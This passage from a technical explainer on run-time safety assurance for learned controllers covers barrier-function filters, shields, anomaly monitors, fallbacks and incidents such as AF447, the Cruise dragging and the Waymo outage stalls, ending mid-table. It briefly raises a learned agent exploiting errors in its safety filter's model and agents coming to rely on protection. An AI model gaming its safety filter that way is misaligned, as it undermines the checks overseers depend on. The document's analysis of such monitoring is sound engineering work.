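*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods in a simulation of one spacecraft approaching another from nearly 10 kilometres away. The approaching spacecraft's speed limit was 0.2 m/s plus about 4 m/s for every kilometre between the two, with a cap of 10 m/s in each direction. The primary controller ignored these limits.

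They built two switches and two filters. One switch and one filter used a formula for the safe set, and the other two simulated a backup controller. All four kept the spacecraft within its limits.

| Method | Computing time, relative to the fastest | Behaviour near a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switch with a formula | 1.00 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
| Filter with a formula | 3.25 | Slowed it before the limit |
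| Switch with a simulated backup | 11.31 | Flipped rapidly between controllers |
| Filter with a simulated backup | 13.33 | Slowed it before the limit |

Simulating the backup added much more computing time than solving the optimisation. Dunlap and colleagues recommend using a formula whenever engineers can find one. They prefer switches where computing power is scarce, and filters for physical tests and operations, because filters interfere less and handle several limits at once better.

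The task suited formulas because the thrusters were strong enough that every state within the limits was also in the safe set, so the engineers did not have to search for a smaller set. The study did not compare fuel use or docking time, so it doesn't show how much each method reduces performance.

### A fighter jet with a hostile pilot

The most demanding test of the idea so far was on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that had earlier carried AI agents in dogfights. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in September 2024 with a filter called Guardrails. They believe these flights were the first use of control barrier functions on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft.

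Guardrails defines its safe set with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state, finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way, and checks that the aircraft would complete the turn. The result is one number, *h*, which is zero at the edge of the safe set.

Guardrails then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command sent = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

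where *λ* = e^(−*β* max(0, *h*)), and designers choose *β*. Deep inside the safe set *λ* is almost 0 and the pilot has full control. At the edge *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control. Suppose the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 20 degrees per second and the backup would roll away at 10. With *λ* = 0.5 the aircraft receives a command to roll towards the area at 5 degrees per second. With *λ* = 0.9 it receives a command to roll away at 7.

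This blend is not exactly the closest safe command. *λ* depends on the aircraft's state and not on the pilot's command, so Guardrails can weaken a harmless command near a limit. But it avoids the optimisation and some calculations that become impractical for a model as large as an aircraft's.

The team completed 14 test points, which covered these limits separately and in combination:

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
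|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled back hard on the stick | Exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to fly through the ceiling, then the floor | Stayed inside, with mild bouncing near the limits |
| A geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll into it for about 25 seconds | Stayed inside |
| Geofence, altitude floor and g-limits together | Attacked the limits several times in ten minutes | Respected the fence and floor, with small g overshoots |

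The filter supervised a human pilot rather than an AI agent. The pilot was deliberately trying to break the limits, which made this a hard test in some ways, and the mathematical guarantee is the same whoever gives the commands. But a learned agent can change its commands much faster than a person can move a stick. It might also discover in training that an error in the filter's model lets it fly closer to an opponent.

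There were also few tests. Even if the 14 successes were independent and typical of service, they would be consistent with a failure rate of almost one in five. The g-limit results also provide little evidence about barrier functions, because Guardrails enforced those limits simply by capping the command.

Singletary and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Their model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The aircraft exceeded its g-limits because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. It bounced near the altitude limits because control kept switching between the pilot and the backup. The team could have reduced the bouncing by giving the pilot less control, but chose not to. Guardrails also intervened further from the altitude floor than necessary, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests because nothing limited its pitch.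 Singletary runs a company, 3Laws, that develops safety technology of this kind.

### Shields for discrete choices

Barrier functions suit commands that can change by small amounts, such as acceleration. Many agents instead choose from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, with no option in between. For these agents, engineers can use a *shield*, which is in effect a table of the actions permitted in each situation.

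*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for learning agents. In its example, an agent learns to save energy by opening and closing the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

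The engineers write these rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with symbols for "always" and "at the next step". A program then builds the shield:

1. It lists every combination of water level and valve history.
2. It marks those that break a rule.
3. It forbids any action that could lead to a marked combination, assuming the worst possible flow of water.
4. If a combination has no permitted action left, the program marks it too and repeats step 3, until nothing changes.

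The example has 602 combinations. The finished shield amounts to this:

| Situation | Permitted action |
|---|---|
| The valve moved less than three seconds ago | Leave it |
| The valve is closed and the level is above 93 litres | Leave it closed |
| The valve is open and the level is below 4 litres | Leave it open |
| The tank is about to overflow or run dry | Move the valve to prevent it |
| Anything else | Open or close |

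The program finds the figure of 93 litres, which is not written into the rules, by working backwards. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to 100. The program has to act before the tank is full, just as the Simplex monitor has to act before the car reaches the wall.

A shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the agent and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. In the second case, the agent can also rank its preferences so that the shield picks the highest-ranked safe action. A shield placed after the agent works even if the agent has finished training, including when it is a locked model that nobody designed to work with a shield.

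Engineers can also use the shield throughout training, so that the agent breaks no rule while it learns. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that a shield placed after the agent must then stay on after deployment. The agent may still propose unsafe actions, because the shield has always corrected them before they could do harm.

The guarantee holds only if the program's description of the tank is right. If the inlet could deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could make the tank overflow.

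### Agents that come to rely on protection

If a filter or shield corrects an agent throughout training, the agent may never learn to behave safely by itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They tested each trained agent with its protection on and off. In some versions, they also slightly reduced the agent's reward whenever the protection intervened.

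These results are for one training algorithm with a switch that simulates its backup. Each row averages ten agents that started from different random numbers:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with protection | Success without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
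| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

They found that agents sometimes become dependent on protection. This varied even between agents trained in the same way, so it was partly due to chance. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not prevent it. Switches that used a formula were the best kind of protection for training, apparently because they intervene only at the last moment and leave the agent freer to explore. Overall, the agents that did best without protection had trained without it and received penalties for breaking limits. Training this way is practical only where crashes are harmless, as in simulation.

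Later studies found similar results. *CBF-RL* (2025) found that agents trained with only a filter did well with the filter on but much worse without it. Agents trained with both a filter and a safety reward still reached their goals without the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that penalising agents when the filter corrected them reduced violations during training.

There is also a good argument for training an agent with the filter it will use in service. In *FAITH* (2026), agents that had not trained with the filter earned less reward because they had not adapted to its corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes agents that learn to choose tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides by their filter.

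Relying on the filter carries some risk even if the filter is permanent, because every correction is a chance for it to fail. Developers can measure an agent's reliance by counting corrections in service and by testing the agent in simulation with the filter off. A sharp drop in success without the filter would show that the agent needs it to complete its tasks as well as to stay safe.

### Checking orders as well as movements

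A filter that checks only for collisions will let a car enter a street it has no permission to use. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds a monitor for high-level commands, such as which lane to take or how fast to go.

Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead to check whether the car would stay safe, keep out of restricted areas, pass every required checkpoint and have enough fuel left to finish. If any check fails, the monitor rejects the command, and the car slows down and follows its lane. In the port, a similar check could stop a tractor with a 20% charge from accepting a job that needs 25%.

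Tsai and Hariri tested this on a simulated highway by deliberately introducing faulty commands, with 108 runs for each method:

| Method | Missions completed | Runs with a restricted-area violation |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 44% | 31% |
| Mission monitor | 73% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults because it had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. In a smaller test with a learned controller, the mission monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

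Missions succeeded in 52% of runs when the monitor looked one step ahead and in 72% when it looked four steps ahead, but looking eight steps ahead barely raised the success rate further. When the researchers introduced no faults, the monitor still rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked.

In all 30 runs that failed, the car had switched to its fallback, and in 24 of them it also broke a driving-safety limit. Slowing down in dense traffic can be dangerous, and it doesn't get a car back to a checkpoint it has missed. A monitor for orders therefore needs a better fallback than slowing down, such as a new route. The car also still entered a restricted area in 15% of runs, which would be far too many for a limit that matters.

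### How filters fail

A filter can act too late if its model is wrong. On the previous section's wet road, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop, even ignoring the brake delay. A filter with *α* = 1 that still assumes dry braking doesn't start slowing the car until it is 45 metres from the wall. Even with full braking from that point, the car would hit the wall at about 6 m/s.

If the distance sensor freezes at 100 metres, the filter will let the car accelerate into the wall. Hobbs and colleagues describe a separate *failure monitor* that checks for stale or unreliable signals and stops the safety system from acting on them. A frozen sensor is fairly easy to catch because its reading should change as the car moves.

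**Conflicting limits.** With the wall 40 metres away, the filter requires *u* ≤ −2. Now suppose a lorry is following so closely that a second limit requires *u* ≥ −1 to prevent it from hitting the car. The car can obey either limit, but not both. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls limits *compatible* in a given state if a single command satisfies all of them. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) points out that checking each limit separately does not establish that they are compatible.

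The machine can also check for such conflicts as it works. In *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Yang and He (2026) describe a controller that calculates, in each cycle, how much room is left for a command that satisfies every current limit. It also predicts this margin one step ahead and uses the result to choose the next command. In the example, the car could then slow down earlier, while gentle braking would still satisfy both limits.

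Guardrails instead handles conflicts between limits by testing one backup manoeuvre against all of them together, so while the aircraft is in the safe set, at least one manoeuvre satisfies every limit. This makes the safe set smaller, since some states may be safe only with a manoeuvre that Guardrails does not test.

Sometimes no command is permitted. If a person steps out 15 metres in front of the car, its spare distance *h* suddenly becomes −10 metres, and the formula requires braking of at least 12 m/s². The brakes can deliver only 8 m/s², so the optimisation has no solution.

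In such cases, engineers often let the filter violate the condition by as little as possible. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that this always produces a command, but not necessarily a safe one. Molnar and colleagues make the same point and add that simply capping the command at what the machine can do also loses the guarantee.

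Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise keeping a backup controller ready for when the filter finds no solution. Here full braking would reduce the speed at impact from 20 m/s to about 13 m/s. They also note that when a collision is inevitable, trying to minimise the damage may be better than steering back towards the safe set. The controller's designers have to decide in advance what counts as damage, and whether swerving into a parked car is better than hitting a person at a lower speed.

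## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and falling back

The guarantee behind a switch, filter or shield holds only while its assumptions are true, such as the assumption in the wall example that the road is dry.

A learned component can also fail under a distribution shift without any sign, as TaxiNet did when an afternoon shadow appeared in the image. An agent therefore needs a way to detect that its assumptions have failed, and a *fallback*, which is what it does when it can no longer continue its task safely.

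### What a monitor can watch

Some assumptions are easy to check. If a car commands braking of 4 m/s² but its motion sensors measure only 2 m/s², the road is slippery or the brakes are weak, and the monitor should allow a longer stopping distance from then on. A camera image is much harder to check.

Cofer sorts monitors for learned components by what they watch. The taxiing examples here are illustrations:

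| What the monitor watches | What raises an alarm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An image of a kind the network handles badly | The light is dimmer than in any training image |
| Internal state | Unusual activity among the network's neurons | Several neurons take values they never took in training |
| Outputs | An estimate that is out of range or inconsistent | The aircraft seems to jump five metres sideways in a tenth of a second |
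| Vehicle state | The vehicle nears or breaks a safety limit | GPS shows the aircraft drifting towards the runway edge |

The vehicle-state monitor works whatever the cause of the problem, but it reacts only after the aircraft has started to go wrong. The other three may warn earlier, although they rely on indirect signs of danger.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes an experiment with three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. One monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the approach it should be flying. For example, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and no more than 4 degrees to either side. It uses ordinary sensors and fixed rules, so engineers can verify it with conventional methods.

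Another monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and *entropy*, which is roughly how varied the pixels are. It rejects an image if any of the four values is extreme compared with the training images. If each test rejects 1% of familiar images, the four together reject between 1% and 4%. They could easily miss a lorry parked on the runway, because such an image may have ordinary values for all four.

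The last monitor checks the values in one of the network's final layers. During development, the researchers record these values for images in which the network found the runway correctly, and draw boxes around the groups of values. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when the values fall outside every box. The same method would suit TaxiNet. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), its three layers before the output contain 100, 50 and 10 neurons, so a monitor would have at most 160 values to check.

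Unfamiliar images don't always cause errors, and familiar ones sometimes do, so the landing researchers judge a monitor by how many wrong answers it stops and how many right answers it rejects. Training conditions can also differ from permitted conditions. When the researchers checked 12,212 training images against the approach the aircraft was supposed to fly, only 64% fell within it, and they removed the rest before training.

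### Watching an aircraft taxi

The system in Cofer's taxiing demonstration checked the learned network against its three conventional position estimates and continually selected the most trustworthy of them. It then commanded normal speed, slow speed or a halt, depending on where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked.

The slow command shortens the aircraft's stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, for instance once the aircraft has passed a confusing patch of runway. The monitors' uncertainty may also shrink in that time. The aircraft therefore stops less often on the runway, where stopping is itself a hazard.

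To provoke failures, the engineers ran two tests. At four in the afternoon they ran a network trained only on morning images, and at noon they ran one trained only on afternoon images. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. These two chosen cases show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would fail.

Cofer's design used an anomaly detector, which checked whether the current image resembled the training data, only to help decide when the aircraft could resume normal speed after slowing or halting. Safety depended on the position estimates. This division seems sensible wherever an independent measurement such as GPS is available. However, Cofer asks whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

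### Conformal anomaly detection

Where no independent measurement exists, engineers have to ask how strange an input looks. *Conformal anomaly detection* turns any measure of strangeness into an alarm with a known rate of false alarms. For the camera on the port's tractor, it would work like this:

1. Engineers choose a *score* that is higher for stranger images. It could be the distance between the network's internal values for an image and the closest values from training.
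2. They calculate the score for some familiar images that they kept out of training. These are the *calibration scores*. Suppose there are 99.
3. In operation, the monitor scores each new image and counts the calibration scores that are at least as high. Suppose it finds 2.
4. It calculates a *p-value*, which is (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03.
5. It raises an alarm if the p-value is no higher than a chosen threshold, such as 0.05.

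In general, with *n* calibration scores,

*p* = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (*n* + 1)

If the new image comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration images, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 5% chance of ranking among the top five. The monitor will therefore raise a false alarm for at most 5% of familiar images, however crude the score is.

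That guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar images the monitor catches. A score drawn at random would also produce false alarms at the promised rate, and it would catch only 5% of the unfamiliar images. With 99 calibration images, the p-value can't go below 1/100, so a port that wanted one false alarm in a million would need 999,999 calibration images.

The calibration images must stay out of training because networks usually fit the images they trained on better than new ones. If the network had trained on the calibration images, they would get low scores, and new images from the same conditions would look strange by comparison.

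The guarantee also assumes that new images of familiar conditions resemble the calibration images. Suppose the port collects its calibration images in June. In November, low sun and wet concrete raise the scores of most images, and alarms sound all day. The monitor has correctly detected a change, but the 5% limit no longer applies, and the port can't tell from the alarms whether the November conditions are harmless or make the tractor drive badly. If the port recalibrates with November images, the alarm rate will return to 5%, but the monitor will then accept November conditions whether or not the tractor can handle them. The port should therefore test the tractor's driving in those conditions before recalibrating.

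Video makes false alarms more frequent. A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate means 360 false alarms an hour. The port could wait for three alarms in a row before responding. If images were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so glare that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next two.

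*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats recognising unfamiliar conditions as detecting a change over time. A car predicts where other road users will go, and a moment later it can compare the prediction with what they did. The monitor has to distinguish a lasting change in the prediction errors from their usual rise and fall in ordinary driving. Designers choose how long the monitor should run on average between false alarms, and a longer interval usually means a longer delay in detecting a real change. At 20 m/s, the car travels another 20 metres into the unfamiliar conditions for each second of delay.

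### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar cases and raises false alarms in 1% of familiar ones. If 1 case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, 100,000 cases divide like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. The monitor is unlikely to raise a false alarm on any one familiar case, but there are so many familiar cases that false alarms outnumber real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

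When the monitor raises no alarm, the probability that a case is unfamiliar falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the system does when an alarm sounds. Suppose each of the port's twenty tractors meets 1,000 cases in a 16-hour day. Together they would produce about 219 alarms, or about one every four and a half minutes, and about 19 would be real. An operator who received them all would soon expect the next one to be false. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can train operators to ignore alerts. But if an alarm only slowed a tractor for five seconds, each tractor would lose less than a minute a day. The port could slow the tractor at the first alarm and call the operator only if the alarm persisted.

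### How far to trust a detector's results

A false-alarm rate of 1% with 95% detection would be an excellent result. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors that monitor agents trained by trial and error, sets the alarm threshold low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies and measures the share of normal cases that also trigger an alarm. A perfect detector would score 0% and a useless one about 95%. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real in the example above.

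Researchers often report a different figure, the *AUROC*, which is the chance that the detector gives a random unfamiliar case a higher score than a random familiar one. The AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a machine in operation has to use one. In the benchmark, the same detector scored best on both measures for eight of the nine kinds of anomaly. The benchmark's advice is to decide first whether false alarms or delays matter more.

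The choice of test cases can also make a detector look better than it is. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* tested whether a detector improves if it compares how likely each step of an agent's behaviour is forwards and in reverse. The full study compared normal and abnormal cases from the same point in time and found no clear benefit. An easier pilot test, which compared cases within single runs, had made the gain in AUROC look ten times larger. In such a test, the abnormal cases come later in the run, so a detector can do well partly by distinguishing late from early.

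Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026, after three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. A driver also filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo stressed that the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions. Its crash record is far better than that of human drivers, but that record doesn't measure how well its cars recognise closed roads. Outsiders can't calculate a detection rate from such incidents because they don't know how many closures the cars handled correctly.

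Some unfamiliar conditions are undetectable in principle from the available data. Black ice can look just like wet concrete. Suppose that the pictures a camera takes on ice and on wet concrete overlap by 90%, meaning that nine-tenths of each set follow the same pattern. No detector can treat identical pictures differently, so for any detector

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + (1 − overlap)

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 11% of the icy pictures. A bigger network or more training data won't raise this limit, but adding a different sensor can, such as a thermometer or one that measures wheel grip.

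Designers also can't know in advance which unfamiliar conditions will arise. A useful detector has to accept nearly all familiar images, so it will also accept any new image that gets a similar score. Engineers can test it on fog, snow and noise, but the results apply to other conditions only if those conditions make images look unfamiliar in a similar way. Some unfamiliar events will therefore always get past the monitors, and designers can't assume the fallback will start in time.

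### Choosing a fallback

The main options all have conditions under which they fail:

| Fallback | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The problem may pass, or become clearer with time | Faster traffic is close behind |
| Stop | The machine can safely stand where it is | It is in the air, on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance |
| Continue in a reduced mode | The remaining sensors and controls are good enough | The reduced mode relies on the part that failed |
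| Call a person | There is time, and the person can see what matters | Seconds count, or many machines call at once |

The car industry uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue. The name is misleading. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the standard defines the term as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest level available. A car stopped in a live traffic lane might qualify.

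In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith describes a four-year effort to add a minimum requirement to the definition. If a car simply pauses in a live lane until a remote worker answers, in a way no human driver would, it arguably still depends on a person for its fallback. Smith would therefore put it a level lower on the industry's scale of automation.

### Handing over at the hardest moment

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its automation was conventional software with no learned parts. The monitoring worked, but the fallback of handing control to the pilots failed.

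Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure an aircraft's airspeed, according to the French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012). The flight computers detected that the measurements disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a *stall*, in which the wings lose much of their lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

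The captain was resting, so two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and in turbulence. They had no training in manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that altitude. They noticed that they had lost their speed readings, but no message clearly indicated that the computers had detected inconsistent measurements. One of them pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute the aircraft was outside the limits of normal flight, and it hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the first false readings.

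The initial failure was small, and the speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. The BEA notes that the safety analysis had included a total loss of airspeed information, on the assumption that pilots would first keep the aircraft steady and then quickly identify the problem. The copilots could do neither, so they never reached the procedure that would have helped them.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning could also go quiet when the stall was at its worst, because when the measured speed falls below 60 knots, the computers treat the measured angle of the wings to the air as invalid and stop the warning. Designers of other monitors can avoid this mistake by treating missing or invalid data as a reason to raise the alarm.

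The same difficulty applies to any agent that hands over only when it meets something it can't handle. Because the agent does the ordinary work, the person gets little practice, and then has to take over the hardest cases without having followed what led up to them. One remedy is a reduced mode that gives the person time. The pilots' procedure called for precautionary settings of pitch and thrust, which don't depend on knowing the airspeed. If the automation had held pitch and thrust steady for a minute and displayed which readings it had rejected, the copilots might have had time to work out what was wrong. The BEA's recommendations included regular practice in recovering from stalls and a study of whether cockpits should display the wing angle directly.

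### Moving when the car should have stayed still

A robotaxi company, Cruise, chose a fallback that moved its cars out of traffic after many kinds of collision. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, this made a serious accident much worse. Koopman reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The car predicts that a pedestrian on a crossing will walk across its lane, and keeps accelerating |
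| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and a Nissan in the next lane meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, when immediate braking would still have avoided her |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
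| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The pedestrian had crossed against a signal and the driver of the Nissan fled, but Koopman argues that the Cruise car could have treated several events as signs of danger before she reached its lane, including a person standing in traffic and a collision a few feet away. The car's sensors had followed her for more than half a minute, but its software lost track of her at the critical moment.

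Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's software chose between pulling over and staying put according to the type of collision. After the impact, it misclassified the collision as one from the side, so the car pulled over. A wide-angle camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them.

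The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against her body, which triggered a degraded mode. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A simple check on the car's own motion limited the harm after the cameras and lasers had failed to, although the software never identified the cause of the slipping.

Consulting a person before moving could have prevented the dragging. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before deciding on its own what to do, and was already moving. Koopman suggests that after a collision, cars should wait briefly for remote advice and should not move until they have located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath.

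A car should stay still whenever it has hit something it can't identify, because stopping in a traffic lane for five seconds does little harm compared with driving over someone. The best argument for moving is that a stationary car blocks traffic and may cause another crash. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that stranded themselves in the street, and Koopman thinks that pressure could have influenced the design. Cruise later adopted the stationary response for this kind of accident, and its updated software would have kept the car from moving in this one.

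The recall covered 950 driverless systems, all of which Cruise listed as having the defect. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Even to show by driving alone that the rate was below once in 10 million miles, the fleet would have to cover about 30 million miles without such a collision. Waiting for the flaw to appear on the road was therefore a poor way to find it. Tests of what the car did after a crash, with a dummy on the ground, might have found it much sooner.

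### Stopping when the traffic needed to move

Two years later, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the affected districts. The cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

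Sometimes, however, a car asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars asked at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited for an answer at junctions and in traffic lanes.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 cars stalled. People had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. At least three got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters, including some on their way to the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once.

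Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the mayor said he had phoned the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road.

Waymo's remote staff could not have driven the cars out of trouble. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. They answer specific questions, and the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars.

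Seventy people are plenty for 3,000 cars if the cars need help at different times. If each request takes a minute to answer, 70 people can handle 70 requests a minute, while 3,000 cars that each ask for help once every two hours send only 25.

Now suppose a power cut affects 1,500 cars, and each one asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. If all of them were moving, they would send 150 requests a minute, more than twice the 70 that the staff could answer. Waiting cars would build up until only 700 were still driving, since 700 cars send 70 requests a minute. The other 800 would be stopped at any given moment, each waiting more than 11 minutes for an answer. These request rates are invented, but waiting cars build up whenever requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. Real delays could be longer, because a stopped car also blocks the cars behind it. Smith noticed robotaxis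 blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the jams.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful because a monitor in any one car would have found little wrong, since a dark traffic light was a familiar event that the car had a rule for. The unfamiliar condition was that hundreds of other cars were sending the same request, which could be detected only from the control centre. A simple count of requests per minute would have revealed it early.

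Waymo gave its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager says that the company can now message the whole fleet, so that cars at dark lights do not need to request help. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritising urgent problems. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would add capacity.

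Sending fewer questions should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check at junctions where other drivers are behaving unpredictably. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the power cut, and a car that no longer asks for help needs to handle such junctions well on its own. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company recalled its cars for a software update in November 2026, partly because they handled manually directed junctions badly.

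Remote advice can be wrong as well as late. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven US companies in 2026 for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all of them said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Federal investigators had found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. None of the seven would disclose how often its remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't judge how much these fleets depend on them.

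### How one event can stop a whole fleet

Human drivers in a power cut make different mistakes at different times, but robotaxis from one company share their software, their remote staff and often their communications network, so a single weakness can affect all of them at once. The company can also correct the whole fleet with one update, as Cruise and Waymo both did.

Waymo's fleet has kept running into such events. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and that one caught fire after driving over a lit firework. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service there again in November because several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams. An update about dark traffic lights doesn't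 help with floods or flat batteries, so the company needs a fallback that works whatever has stopped the cars.

Operators can prepare for this without predicting the event. They can limit the number of cars in each district to what staff could help or tow if all of them stopped at once. They can keep each battery charged enough for the car to reach a parking place after hours in a jam. They can also give emergency services a quick way to move a car or declare an area off limits to the whole fleet. San Francisco officials told Waymo they expect it to respect such boundaries around emergency scenes.

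The port's arrangement has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the yard lights fail, all twenty tractors will call their one operator. At a minute per call, the last will wait nearly twenty minutes, perhaps under a crane or on the railway crossing. Each tractor therefore needs something safe to do while it waits. It could drive at walking pace to the nearest marked bay, using its laser sensors instead of its cameras, as long as nothing has touched it and it can account for everyone nearby. Otherwise, it should stay where it is, and the operator should see its call first.

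## Learning and updates after release

Suppose the port's tractors have driven 3,000 hours without a failure, enough to claim with 95% confidence that they fail at most once in 1,000 hours. The developer then retrains the network on camera images from the autumn. The 3,000 hours are evidence about the old version, and retraining can damage good behaviour, as it did with TaxiNet.

Frequent updates make the problem worse. Twenty tractors working 16 hours a day need just over nine days to collect 3,000 hours. If the developer releases a new version every week, each version will be replaced before it reaches that total. If each tractor learned separately as it worked, the port would have twenty different versions. Even if they then stopped changing, each tractor would need about six months to collect its own 3,000 hours.

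### Three ways to let an agent change

| Arrangement | What changes in service | What the old evidence still supports |
|---|---|---|
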